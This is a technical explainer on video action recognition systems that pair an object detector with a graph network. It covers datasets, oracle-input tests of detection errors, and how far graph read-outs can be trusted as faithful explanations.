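# Recognising actions with an object detector and a graph network: how to inspect each stage and how far to trust what it shows

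## What the two-stage design is and what it promises

Action recognition is the task of naming what happens in a video. The input is a short clip, which to a computer is a sequence of colour images, and the output is a label from a fixed list, such as "open door" or "put cup in sink". A classifier gives every label on the list a score, and the label with the highest score becomes the answer. (Some datasets split the label into a verb and a noun, and some allow several labels for one clip.)

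Most video classifiers today are end-to-end networks. A single neural network takes in the pixels and outputs the scores, and training adjusts everything in between only to get the labels right. A clip of eight frames at 224 by 224 pixels comes to about 1.2 million numbers. The network computes more numbers from these to reach a label, and none of them comes with a name that a person could check against the video.

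Anyone deciding whether to trust an action label needs to know what evidence the network used. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, give the example of a kitchen robot that has to recognise "put-down plate". The network may rely mainly on the plate's appearance or mainly on the downward movement. If it relies on the plate, it will fail when a hand covers the plate, and if it relies on the movement, it will fail when someone lowers something else. Test accuracy can be the same in both cases. The usual tool for inspecting the network, a saliency map (a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the output), does not separate the two kinds of evidence. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) describes the decision-making of video models as still "largely opaque".

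The two-stage design splits the classifier into a detection stage and a graph stage. The detection stage finds the objects in each frame, and the graph stage computes the action label from those objects and the links between them. The hope is that a person can read the list of objects passed from the first stage to the second.

### One clip, from pixels to label

For example, a two-second clip might show a person putting a cup in a sink. The detection stage runs on each frame separately, and for the first frame it returns three entries: a person, a cup and a sink.

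Each entry includes a box, given as four numbers that define a rectangle around the object. Some detectors also return a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. This helps when a hand wraps around the cup and their rectangles overlap almost completely. Each entry also has a class label, which is a word from the detector's own vocabulary, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the detector's output supports that label. Systems normally drop entries whose confidence is below some threshold, so a half-hidden cup with a score of 0.3 may never reach the graph stage, even if it matters to the action.

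The remaining part is the object feature vector, a long list of numbers that describes the object and that no person can read directly. *Object Level Visual Reasoning in Videos* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2018) gives each object 2,229 numbers: 2,048 for its appearance and how that appearance changes, 100 for the shape of its mask, and the remaining 81 for its class. Class labels such as "person", "cup" and "sink" are therefore a small fraction of what the graph stage receives.

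In the graph, each detected object becomes a node that carries the object's feature vector. Three objects in eight frames make 24 nodes. An edge links two nodes. It may carry a named relation, such as "above" or "holding", or just a weight, which is a number for how strongly one node should influence the other. The table of all these weights is the adjacency matrix, here 24 rows by 24 columns.

In many networks the weights are attention weights. For each clip, the network computes each weight from the feature vectors of the two nodes it connects, and usually scales the weights coming into a node so that they add up to 1. For the cup in one frame, the weights might be 0.6 from the person, 0.3 from the sink and 0.1 from the cup itself.

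Message passing uses these weights to update each node. For the cup, the network multiplies the person's vector by 0.6, the sink's by 0.3 and the cup's own by 0.1, adds the results, and passes the sum through a small learned function to get the cup's new vector. It updates every other node the same way and typically repeats the step a few times. The node labelled "cup" then holds a mixture of information about the cup, person and sink, so a decision attributed to that node may not be based on the cup alone.

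Finally, the graph stage combines the nodes into one vector, and a last layer turns that vector into action scores. "Put cup in sink" gets the highest score.

Putting a cup in a sink and taking it out involve the same three objects, often in the same positions, and differ only in the order of events. A graph of a single frame can't distinguish the two actions, so the model has to link objects across frames. Baradel and colleagues do this by pairing the objects in each frame with the objects in an earlier one.

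### Three claims

The case for building a classifier this way comes down to three claims:

1. A person can see what the detection stage found.
2. A person can see which objects and interactions decided the label.
3. When the label is wrong, a person can tell which stage caused the error.

These claims need different evidence, and one can hold while another fails, so it is a mistake to group them under the word "interpretable", as people tend to do.

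The detector's output is the easier part to inspect. If the boxes are drawn on the frames with their class labels and confidences, a viewer can see when the detector has mistaken a cup for a bowl. But some designs use boxes that mark only that something is there, with no class label, so the viewer has to identify the object.

Showing what decided the label is a much bigger promise. The boxes show what was available to the graph stage, which may have used all of it or almost none. Showing what it used requires a read-out, meaning a list or ranking of objects and interactions offered as the reason for the decision. The obvious source for a read-out is the graph's edge weights. Another is a separate attribution method, an algorithm that gives each input a share of the credit for the output. Using a graph does not make the calculation on it readable. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which tests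 explanations of driving actions, reports that its graph network adds context from every object in the scene but results in "a non-interpretable model and the need for external feature attribution".

It seems reasonable to trace each error to one of the two stages. Suppose someone puts a cup in a sink and the system answers "put bowl in sink". If the detections include a bowl but no cup, the error is in the detection stage; if they include the cup, it is in the graph stage, which relates the objects. Baradel and colleagues sort their failures this way and picture two of them. In one, the system finds a person and a mobile phone but misses that the hand touches the phone. In the other, it finds a wine glass but reports contact with a cup. The system found the object both times, which suggests that the graph stage failed. However, the phone may have been too small to yield a useful mask and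 features, and the picture can't show whether it was.

A cleaner method is to give the graph stage human annotations instead of the detector's output (an oracle input) and see whether the error goes away. *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* (2018), which concerns questions about still images, includes a setting like this, where the model receives the true objects and relations.

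There is also an underlying assumption that the label depends only on the detected objects, but often it doesn't. Many systems have a bypass branch, a second path from the video to the label that skips the objects. Baradel and colleagues, for example, average the scores from their object path with those from an ordinary whole-frame path. In a system like that, the boxes can all be correct while the label comes from the look of the kitchen. The claim about seeing detections still holds, but the other two become doubtful.

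### Plausible and faithful read-outs

A read-out can look right and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Suppose the read-out for the cup clip lists "person–cup" and "cup–sink", but the classifier has learned to predict "put cup in sink" whenever a sink is in view and an arm moves downwards, because most such clips in its training data had that label. Painting the cup out of every frame would then leave the prediction unchanged.

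*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The paper is about language software, but the distinction applies equally to other models. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a read-out with "tap" and "dish towel" at the top looks absurd, but it may be faithful to a model that relies on kitchen furniture, which would be very useful to know before deploying the model.

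An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because a person who understood how the model worked would not need the explanation, and a person who doesn't can only judge whether it sounds plausible.

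Object graphs are especially prone to this problem because they look reasonable to people, who also describe actions in terms of named things and the relations between them. The cup clip has only three pairs of objects (person–cup, cup–sink, person–sink), and all three make sense, so a read-out that picked a pair at random would always look plausible.

Researchers therefore disagree about whether to call such designs interpretable before testing them. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) says that scene graphs, whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations, provide "naturally interpretable explanations aligned with visual structure". Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming this. They call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted", and say the explanations it yields should face the same tests as any others.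 Their warning seems right for the graph stage, where the arithmetic is as opaque as in any other neural network, but it applies less to the list of detections, an intermediate output that anyone can compare with the video.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness will probably never be found, and they want researchers to measure degrees of it for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead, and the conclusions can change with the task and the model.

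### Where the design came from

The design took shape in 2018, when several groups joined object detectors to networks that compute over pairs or graphs of objects, mostly to improve accuracy. Baradel and colleagues argued that whole-frame networks miss fine differences in how people handle things. On one dataset of kitchen videos, their network scored 40.9%, against 34.2% for the better of two standard networks. Their diagrams of learned interactions come at the end, after the accuracy results. Each diagram adds up the activity of object pairs over all the videos of a class, so it can show that "person" and "bed" go together in clips of people touching beds, but not why a particular clip got its label. Another system from that year, which linked unlabelled boxes across frames by similarity and overlap, was also built for accuracy and also had a bypass branch.

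Qi, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Human-Object Interactions by Graph Parsing Neural Networks*, came closest to promising an explanation. Their network learns its own adjacency matrix, and they present the resulting graph as an explanation of the scene, for instance through a strong link between a person and a knife, with the label "lick". DARPA, the US defence research agency, partly funded the work through its explainable-AI programme. However, the experiments measure accuracy, mostly on still images, and the one video dataset has 120 videos. (Their "readout function" is the layer that outputs the label, not an explanation.) By the end of the year, *Spatio-Temporal Action Graph Networks* (2018) had given the division of labour a name, listing a "Detection Stage" before the stages that process relations.

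*Explainable Video Action Reasoning via Prior Knowledge and State Transitions* (Zhuo, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a system designed from the start to explain its decisions. It detects objects, their states and their relations in every frame, tracks them, and then applies hand-written rules instead of a graph network. If a microwave goes from "closed" to "open" at frame 216, the system reports the action "open" along with the object, the place and the moment. The rule that fired is the reason for the label, so at that step the explanation matches how the decision was made. But somebody has to define every object, state and action in advance. A learned graph stage removes that work, but it no longer guarantees that the explanation matches the decision.

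The design is still in use. In *Learning to Evolve Scenes* (2026), a node consists of visual features from the object's crop, a box and a class label, much as in 2018, and the accompanying dataset has 3.8 million graphs. *Prompt-guided Disentangled Representation for Action Recognition* (2025) extends Qi and colleagues' network to model edges over time. *G3Ego* (2026) builds graphs of first-person video that include a node for the main verb. That node starts with a description of the whole frame, so here the information from outside the objects enters through the graph itself.

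The accuracy argument for the two-stage design has held up less well. Baradel and colleagues' 2018 system scored 36.0% on the Something-Something dataset. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports 71.8% for V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder with no object stage. The second score is for a later version of the dataset, so the two aren't directly comparable, but it is now hard to argue that a video model needs an object detector to do well. The case for the design therefore rests more on inspection.

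There is little research on inspection. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and sorts its methods into seven categories, including graph-structured explanation. It lists this category's strength as keeping the relations between things, where most methods score each input separately, and its weakness as "limited empirical validation and scalability". The one worked example, GNN-XAR, builds its graphs from motion, door and appliance sensors in a smart home, not from video. The review counts GNN-XAR among systems with built-in interpretability, yet its explanations come from an adapted version of GNNExplainer, a separate procedure that searches for the part of the graph that best preserves the prediction. This suggests that it is easy to mistake a graph-based system for one that explains itself. The review leans towards sensor data throughout,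 so it is weak evidence about video.

### Datasets that recur

- Something-Something: more than 100,000 short clips in 174 classes that leave the object blank, such as "Picking [something] up", from Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*.
- VLOG: everyday interactions from internet lifestyle vlogs, with labels for which objects a hand touches, from Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues (2017), in *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions*.
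- EPIC-Kitchens: 55 hours of first-person kitchen video with 39,596 action segments in the original release, *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), and over 100 hours with 89,977 segments in the enlarged EPIC-KITCHENS-100, by the count in *Continuous Human Action Recognition for Human-Machine Interaction* (2022).
- Charades with Action Genome: household videos in 157 action classes, to which *Action Genome* (2019) adds boxes and relations on 234,253 frames, with 35 object classes and 25 kinds of relationship.
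- ActivityNet: untrimmed internet videos of everyday human activities.
- nuScenes: 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, with 3D boxes for 23 object classes, from Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*.

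## Building and checking the object detection stage

The graph stage can relate only the objects it receives from the detector. If the detector misses a cup, message passing can't recover it, and anyone who looks at the finished graph will see a person and a sink, with no obvious sign that the cup is missing. The detector's settings therefore limit what an explanation can contain, though papers tend to list them under implementation details.

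### The detector and its vocabulary

Most detectors recognise only a fixed set of object classes. Baradel and colleagues used Mask R-CNN, which returns a mask for every box, with the 80 everyday classes of the COCO image dataset. These include cups, sinks and mobile phones, but not towels, pillows or hands. One of the questions in VLOG is whether a hand touched a towel, and the system's average precision on it was 37.6%, ahead of both whole-frame networks in the comparison. (Average precision is high when the clips that have the label rank at the top.) The evidence must have come from the bypass branch or from other detected objects, because a towel could never appear in the list of detections that an inspector sees.

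In *Something-Else*, Materzynska, Xiao and colleagues (2019) cut the vocabulary to two classes, "hand" and "object", so a viewer has to go back to the video to learn what each "object" is. They wanted a model that recognises "taking something out of something" whatever the things are, so they tested it on combinations of verb and object absent from its training data. The basic model gets each box's position and size, but not the object's appearance. It does well on putting and taking, and badly on poking and tearing, where the object changes but its box may hardly move.

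*ViGAT* (Gkalelis, Daskalakis and Mezaris, 2022) describes a system for recognising events in internet videos. Its detector gives every box a class label, but the network uses only the appearance of what is in the box, and the labels are just for display. If the detector labelled a dog "sheep", the decision would stay the same but the explanation would be wrong. Baradel and colleagues' network takes the class as part of its input, so the same mistake could change its decision.

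Open-vocabulary detectors search an image for whatever a text phrase describes, rather than for a fixed list of objects. In *G3Ego*, a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and produces text) writes a caption for each frame, a parser extracts the object names, and a detector called GroundingDINO looks for each of them. The detector therefore never looks for an object that the caption leaves out. The system averages the features of several instances of the same kind of object, so two cups become one. It counts a hand as interacting with an object when their boxes overlap, so a hand passing in front of a plate also counts. If it finds no hand, it fills in zeros, so the next stage receives the same input whether the hand is hidden or absent.

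It's hard to say how much such errors matter. *Egocentric Action Recognition with Objects and Vision-Language Affordances* (Boix-Aldeguer, Benavent-Lledo and colleagues, 2026) points out that work with open-vocabulary detectors rarely measures how much accuracy is lost by using detected boxes instead of annotated ones. Its own measurements are the most detailed recent ones, but they use a fixed vocabulary of 20 classes. They were made on MECCANO, a set of 20 first-person videos of people assembling a toy motorbike.

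### How many objects, and how many pixels

A detector usually returns more boxes than the graph stage needs, so the system keeps only those with the highest confidence scores. Gkalelis and colleagues keep 50 per frame and sample 120 frames from each ActivityNet video, or 6,000 detections per video. Materzynska and colleagues keep four per frame and fill any empty slots with zeros. Four seems closer to the number of objects involved in an action. Materzynska's annotators marked an average of 2.41 boxes per frame, and *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) notes that a few hands and handled objects dominate nearly every informative frame of first-person video.

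A short list of detections can leave out the object that matters, because confidence measures how clearly something looks like a cup, not whether the cup is part of the action. A kitchen sink in full view will probably outrank a screw held between two fingers, so keeping only the top four detections may drop the screw. A long list keeps the screw but adds irrelevant objects, which also lowers accuracy. On MECCANO, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, 53.9% of the detections matched no object that took part in the action. Giving the model more than four frames per clip didn't help when the objects came from the detector. Boix-Aldeguer and colleagues suspect that each extra frame mostly added idle objects.

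Frame resolution limits what the detector can find. The Something-Something videos that Baradel and colleagues used averaged 100 by 157 pixels, while Mask R-CNN was trained on images of 800 by 800. Reasoning over detected objects instead of grid cells improved results by 0.7 points on Something-Something, compared with 2.0 on EPIC-Kitchens and 2.3 on VLOG, which have larger frames. Baradel and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to resolution.

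Resolution also matters after detection. Their system takes each object's appearance from a 14 by 14 grid over a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, so a phone 16 pixels wide in that frame fills about one cell. The detector works on the original frame and can find and name the phone correctly even when the feature vector that goes to the graph stage describes mostly fingers, so drawing the box on the video won't reveal the problem.

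Hand-held objects often define the action, but they are hard to detect because the hand covers part of them. The MECCANO detector found 62.0% of the annotated boxes. It did worst on small parts such as the wrench, the wheel axle and the rod, and best on large objects such as the instruction booklet. Deng, Wang and Chau (2025), in *Egocentric Human-Object Interaction Detection*, say that a lack of benchmarks and methods suited to severe occlusion by hands has slowed progress in the field. They built a dataset of over 27,000 first-person images labelled with hand, verb and object, and a method that also uses the estimated shape of the hand, which is still available when the object is barely visible.

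The last choice is whether to track objects from frame to frame. Materzynska and colleagues do. A Kalman filter uses each box's past movement to predict where it will appear next, and a matching algorithm pairs the predictions with the new detections. This gives each object a history, which the model needs to tell putting from taking. But if a hand covers a cup and then uncovers a bowl beside it, the tracker may join the two into one history. The output would not show the swap if the detector's only labels are "hand" and "object". ViGAT avoids such mistakes by not tracking. It condenses the objects in each frame before relating the frames, so it has no record that the cup in one frame is the cup in the next.

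### Measuring what detection errors cost

The oracle-input test puts a number on these losses. It has three steps:

1. Run the system on the test clips with the detector's own output, and record the accuracy.
2. Replace the detections with objects that people have marked in the same frames. Compute the feature vectors from the new boxes in the usual way, leave the graph stage as it is, and record the accuracy again.
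3. Subtract the first score from the second. The gap is the cost of detection errors for this graph stage on this data.

The best-known result comes from *Action Genome*, which reports mean average precision (average precision averaged over all the actions) on Charades. The best earlier system, which used no scene graphs, scored 42.5%. The score was 44.3% with predicted scene graphs and 60.3% with oracle ones. Taken at face value, the predicted graphs gave about a tenth of the gain that perfect graphs would bring.

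The 16 points cover mistakes about relations as well as objects, because the oracle graphs also contain human labels for relations such as "holding". Another experiment in the same paper partly separates the two by counting how many annotated relations a model recovers in its top 20 guesses. The best model recovered 35.6% from the image alone, 46.7% with the annotated boxes added, and 49.4% with both the boxes and their class labels. Finding the objects was therefore a bigger problem than naming them, but even with perfect objects the model missed about half the relations.

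The annotations are also a problem because the annotators saw the action label before they started and boxed only the objects involved in the action. If there are four cups on the table and the oracle input contains only one, the graph stage is given information about which cup matters that no ordinary detector could supply. However, the annotations cover only some frames, which is why the paper says 60.3% is not an upper bound.

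The gap also depends on the graph stage. Oracle graphs beat predicted ones by 1.6 points (30.4% against 28.8%) when the model had one training example for each new action, and by 7.8 points when it had ten. A graph stage that has learned little can't make much use of better object detections, so a small gap is weak evidence of a good detector.

In *Something-Else* the oracle supplies boxes but no relations, so the comparison is cleaner. The basic model classified 47.1% of clips correctly with annotated boxes and 34.1% with detected ones. The best version that used only boxes got 51.4% and 37.2%, while an ordinary whole-frame network got 46.8%. That best version was therefore 4.6 points better than the whole-frame network with annotated boxes, but 9.6 points worse with a real detector. A paper that reported only the oracle result would mislead readers about which system to use. Here too, though,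 the annotators boxed only the objects involved in the action.

Boix-Aldeguer and colleagues measured how much of the gap comes from this selection. An object model combined with a whole-frame network scored 68.4% with annotated boxes and 49.0% with detected ones, and they switched from annotated to detected boxes in stages. Removing the objects that the detector had missed lowered the score by 7.3 points. Replacing the remaining annotated boxes with the matching detections, which had errors in position and class, lowered it by just under 3 more. Adding the idle objects lowered it by another 9.2, so nearly half of the gap came from objects that were present but had no part in the action. Some of these extra boxes were duplicates or badly placed, so the figure is a little too high. The test used only frames with at least one active object, but a system in ordinary use would also have to handle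 frames with none.

| Test | No object input | Detected objects | Annotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Action Genome*, objects and whole frames | 42.5 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
| Materzynska and colleagues, boxes only | 46.8 | 37.2 | 51.4 |
| Materzynska and colleagues, boxes and whole frames | 46.8 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Boix-Aldeguer and colleagues, objects only | 44.9 | 37.8 | 64.3 |
| Boix-Aldeguer and colleagues, objects and whole frames | 44.9 | 49.0 | 68.4 |

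(The first row gives mean average precision and the others the percentage of clips with the right top label. The datasets differ, so only comparisons within a row mean much.)

The gap looks smaller when the system has a bypass branch, a whole-frame network that shares in the decision. Adding one reduces the gap from 14.2 points to 6.6 in *Something-Else*, and from about 26 to about 19 on MECCANO. This happens because the system depends less on the detector, which is no better than before. On MECCANO, the weight on the whole-frame network went up when the objects came from the detector. Anyone assessing the detection stage should therefore run the test with the bypass branch switched off.

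Class labels suffer most when a real detector replaces the annotated boxes, which makes the model harder to inspect. With annotated boxes, the MECCANO object model did about as well from class names alone (63.7%) as from its full input (63.3%). With detected boxes, it scored 33.8% from class names alone and 36.4% from the image inside the box, the same as from its full input. So with a real detector, the model gets most of its information from appearance, which a person can't read off the list of detected objects.

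The MECCANO detector had trained on the same videos as the graph stage, and its average precision was 94.3% on those videos, against 31.6% on the test videos. A graph stage trained on the detector's output for the training videos would not be exposed to the mistakes it has to handle later. Boix-Aldeguer and colleagues trained on annotated boxes instead, but these include only objects that take part in the action, which may be why idle objects harmed performance so much. A better remedy would be to train the graph stage on detections from videos that the detector hasn't trained on, though this requires more data or several detectors.

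### Tracing a wrong label to a stage

You can't tell from averages what went wrong in a particular clip. For example, ViGAT misclassified a video of someone removing ice from a car as "shoveling snow". Gkalelis and colleagues show the objects that ranked as most important in the top frame, including a person and snow, which fit either action. The detector missed the car, which is clearly visible in the frame and would have distinguished the two actions.

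In a detection fault like this one, an inspector will find the object that separates the two labels in the picture but not in the list of detections. Gkalelis and colleagues blame the detector, and they are probably right, but they don't report adding the car by hand and running the video again, which would have tested that explanation. ViGAT also has a bypass branch that takes in whole frames, including the car, so the missing box can't fully explain the error.

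Baradel and colleagues' system, the Object Relation Network, missed the contact between a hand and a phone, and reported a cup for a wine glass. The detection stage may have caused the first error, although both look like graph faults because the objects were on the list. COCO has no class for hands, so the graph stage had to work out the contact from the outline of a whole person and from a phone that may have filled a single grid cell. Testing the graph stage with an annotated hand and a sharper view of the phone would help locate the fault. If it still missed the contact, the fault would be in the graph stage.

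A better detector would not have changed the result in the wine-glass clip, so that failure counts against the later stage. But the label list is also partly responsible. The 30 contact labels in the VLOG results include a cup but no glass, so the system could only have been right by reporting no contact with a cup while a hand was holding something very like one.

Some errors come from a mismatch between the stages. In one MECCANO clip, a person took a bolt while the instruction booklet lay idle on the table, and the system output "check booklet". The detector had correctly found the booklet, but the graph stage had been trained on lists in which every object was involved in the action, so it used the booklet too. Boix-Aldeguer and colleagues tried to fix this by asking a vision-language model whether a hand was touching each object, and dropping the object if the answer was no. This corrected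 the clip, but across all clips the filter removed only 12.1% of the idle objects, along with 3.7% of the active ones. In one blurred frame it removed the bolt that the person was taking. On its own, the filter recovered half a point of the 9.2 lost.

### Detecting objects with the action in view

Errors like these have led some researchers to reject the split between detection and action reasoning. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Detection and Interaction Reasoning for Object-Centric Action Recognition*, argue that a detector trained without knowledge of the action easily overlooks the objects that matter. It tends to detect whatever stands out in a still image, such as a bed in the background, even when the action involves a small book.

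Their alternative, DAIR, trains detection and action recognition together. A video network turns the whole clip into feature vectors, one for each small patch of the video. A second module predicts boxes for hands and objects from these vectors, so it can use movement as well as appearance. A third module uses the hands' positions and movement to score how likely each object is to be part of the interaction. The network then weights the object vectors by these scores and puts them back among the patch vectors, and the remaining layers process them together to produce the label.

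On *Something-Else*, average precision for objects rose to 75.2%, from 65.6% for a separately trained Faster R-CNN, but stayed at 80.7% for hands. The annotations cover only objects in use, so a detector scores better here partly by ignoring other objects. Action accuracy was 66.8%, compared with about 63.4% for the same video network without the object modules. The modules added only about 8% more computation. When Li and colleagues used annotated boxes to pick the right objects from DAIR's candidates, accuracy rose to 72.3%. Giving the network just the number of active objects in each frame raised it to 69.7%. Choosing the right objects therefore remains a problem even for a detector trained on the action.

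The drawback is that the stages are much harder to separate. The 72.3% comes from using annotations to filter boxes that DAIR has already proposed, so it isn't an oracle-input result, because the annotations can't restore an object DAIR missed. The patch vectors reach the label alongside the object vectors, forming a bypass branch that can't be switched off without changing the network. The list of objects is also less useful as a check. A separate detector produces its list before any action is computed, so the list can contradict the label. In DAIR the same training shapes both, so when the predicted action is wrong, the listed objects could be wrong in a way that matches it. Li and colleagues don't test for this.

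Li and colleagues' results on furniture assembly give some reason to worry. The original videos are 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but the network takes in 224 by 224, so small parts almost vanish. Average precision was 99.1% for the person but 2.3% for table legs, 1.7% for rear panels and 0.4% for side panels. Even so, average recall over the actions rose from 47.6% to 53.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that the network finds the person and gathers information from the surroundings. That may be a good way to recognise the action, but someone checking the detections for a table leg would usually not find it, even when the action label was right.

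## Building the graph stage

The designer of the graph stage decides what information each node holds, which nodes to link and how to combine them. These decisions limit what people can learn from the graph, whichever explanation method they use later.

### What a node carries

A node that contains only a box is the easiest to check, because anyone can draw the box on the frame and see whether it fits. But two boxes that move together could be a hand with a cup or a hand with a phone, because the nodes don't include object labels.

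A node that carries only a class label doesn't record where the object is. The label is usually a one-hot vector, a list with one place for each class. For a cup, it has a 1 in the place for "cup" and a 0 everywhere else. A person can read the whole vector, but two cups on the same table have identical nodes, and nothing in the graph shows which one is near the hand.

Named relations on the edges, such as "above", "inside" or "touching", describe some of the missing geometry. Ou, Mi and Chen show in *Object-Relation Reasoning Graph for Action Recognition* that these relations can distinguish actions involving the same objects. If the relation between a person and a chair changes from "sitting on" to "not contacting", the person has stood up. If it changes the other way, the person has sat down. An inspector can check each relation against the video, but the graph leaves out anything the vocabulary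 has no word for, such as how full a cup is.

*Learning to Evolve Scenes* tests how much information object labels and relations hold alone. A language model answered questions about long first-person videos. It got 38.2% right with no information about the video, 64.6% with the labels and relations, 71.6% with a picture of each object added, and 72.8% with the full frames instead. So the labels and relations, which are the readable part of the graph, gave about three quarters of the improvement that the full frames gave. This may overstate the value of the labels, because the same model had also written the descriptions used to build the graphs, and it saw whole frames when it wrote them. Answering questions is also a different task from naming actions.

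Learned appearance features are the least readable, and ViGAT has 768 of them for each object. An inspector can look at the picture inside an object's box, but can't tell whether the network relied on, for example, a cup's colour, its handle or the fingers around it.

How a system computes these numbers also matters. Gkalelis and colleagues cut each object out of the frame first, so the vector can only describe what is inside the box. Baradel and colleagues run the whole frame through an image network and then collect the values inside the object's mask. Each of those values already draws on a larger part of the frame, so the cup's vector may describe the sink behind it before any message passing. Their training includes a penalty that keeps the detector's class label recoverable from the vector, but it doesn't keep other information out.

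In their system, the readable parts of a node, its class label and mask shape, were less useful for recognising actions than its appearance. With the bypass branch switched off, the network scored 22.0% on EPIC-Kitchens from class labels alone, 21.9% from mask shapes alone, 28.5% from appearance alone and 29.9% from all three. On VLOG, the corresponding mean average precision was 13.4%, 7.2%, 22.9% and 27.1%.

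### The Object Relation Network

For each frame t, Baradel and colleagues' Object Relation Network picks an earlier frame and pairs every object in it with every object in frame t, without using an adjacency matrix. Four objects in one frame and five in the other give 20 pairs. Some pairs will show the same object, such as a cup, at two different moments. These pairs are useful for recognising movement, but nothing in the network marks them as the same object.

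A small network, h, processes each pair. It takes the two objects' feature vectors, 4,458 numbers in total, passes them through two layers of 512 units and outputs another 512 numbers. It uses the same learned weights for every pair. The system then adds up the outputs:

g_t = Σ h(o_j, o_k)

Here o_j is an object in the earlier frame, o_k is an object in frame t, and the sum runs over all pairs. The result, g_t, is a single list of 512 numbers describing how the objects relate across the two frames.

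A recurrent unit then combines these lists over time. It keeps a running state, r_t, of 256 numbers, and updates it at each frame from the new list and the previous state:

r_t = f(g_t, r_{t−1})

Finally, the system adds up the states from all the frames, and a linear layer turns the total into action scores.

This design is easier to inspect than most because, before the addition, each of the 20 terms depends on just two nodes, so a person can tell which pair it belongs to. The addition leaves only 512 numbers, which the recurrent unit then processes. It also makes the result sensitive to the number of detections. One false box in the later frame adds four more terms, and the terms can't cancel each other out because they contain no negative numbers.

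The function h does not have to work on pairs, so Baradel and colleagues also tried single objects, groups of three, and pairs from within a single frame. The table gives the scores for a smaller version of the system that used four frames per video, with the bypass branch off.

| What h takes at a time | EPIC-Kitchens (accuracy, %) | VLOG (mean average precision, %) |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 28.25 | 26.48 |
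| Two objects from different frames | 29.94 | 27.14 |
| Two objects from the same frame | 29.25 | 26.78 |
| Three objects | 22.61 | 27.05 |

Pairs did best on both datasets, but they beat single objects by only 1.7 and 0.7 points. Because terms that each describe one object do almost as well, a large person–cup term is weak evidence that the network needed the interaction between the person and the cup.

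Interactions may still matter. Baradel and colleagues point out that a network fed one object at a time can learn about combinations, because its later layers work on the sum of all the objects. If the sum shows both a hand and a cup, those layers can respond to the two together. The interaction is then represented somewhere in the later layers, and no term in the sum corresponds to it.

The poor result for groups of three on EPIC-Kitchens is harder to interpret. Nine objects can form 84 groups of three, and each group gives h a longer input, so the network may have had too little data to learn from. The class-label and mask-shape versions also scored about 22% on this dataset, which may be roughly what the network scores when it has learned little about the objects.

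### Space-time region graphs

The 2018 system that links unlabelled boxes across frames puts the objects from a whole clip into one graph. It takes up to 50 boxes from each of 16 frames, giving up to 800 nodes with 512 numbers each. It stores two kinds of edges in separate adjacency matrices.

Similarity edges can link any two boxes in the clip. The network multiplies one box's vector x_i by a learned matrix w, and the other's vector x_j by a different learned matrix w′, and takes the dot product of the results (it multiplies them number by number and adds up the products):

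F(x_i, x_j) = (w x_i) · (w′ x_j)

It then applies a softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

G_ij = exp F(x_i, x_j) / Σ_j exp F(x_i, x_j)

The name "similarity" is a little misleading. Training adjusts w and w′ to recognise the action correctly, so a high weight may link a laptop to the same laptop in a later frame or to the person typing on it.

Space-time edges link boxes that overlap in neighbouring frames. For a box i in one frame and a box j in the next, the system computes the overlap σ_ij, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It then divides by the sum of the overlaps for box i:

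G_ij = σ_ij / Σ_j σ_ij

If the cup's box has an overlap of 0.6 with the cup's box in the next frame and 0.2 with the hand's, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Another matrix does the same for overlaps with the previous frame. An inspector can recompute all these weights from the boxes with a calculator, but has no comparable check for the similarity edges.

Message passing uses the same formula for every matrix:

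Z = G X W

X has one row per node, G holds the weights for mixing those rows, and the learned matrix W transforms every mixture in the same way. Using all the graph matrices together in each layer made the system less accurate, so it has one branch for similarity and another for overlap, each with three layers. The system adds the two branches' outputs, averages over the nodes, and appends the bypass branch's vector for the whole video.

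### ViGAT

Gkalelis and colleagues argue that a single graph over the whole video takes too much memory, which limits how many frames a system can use. For the 6,000 detections in an ActivityNet video, the adjacency matrix would have 36 million entries. They instead build a graph of 50 objects for each of the 120 frames, then another graph whose nodes are the frames. The adjacency matrices of these graphs have about 314,000 entries in total.

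The same block of operations handles both levels. For the objects in one frame, it works as follows:

1. It scores every ordered pair of objects with two learned transformations and a dot product: e_kl = (W x_k + b) · (W′ x_l + b′).
2. It squares the scores and divides by the row total to get the adjacency matrix A: a_kl = e_kl² / Σ_l e_kl².
3. It passes messages twice. In each layer, the new table of nodes is σ(A Z W_m), where Z is the table from the layer before, W_m is that layer's learned matrix, and σ rescales the numbers and sets negative ones to zero.
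4. It averages the 50 nodes into one vector of 768 numbers for the frame.

The 120 frame vectors then go through the same four steps, with the same learned weights, to give one vector for the video. The bypass branch also applies the block to features from whole frames. Sharing the weights cuts this part of the system from 8.4 million parameters to 3.85 million, and on one dataset accuracy rose by 0.26 points.

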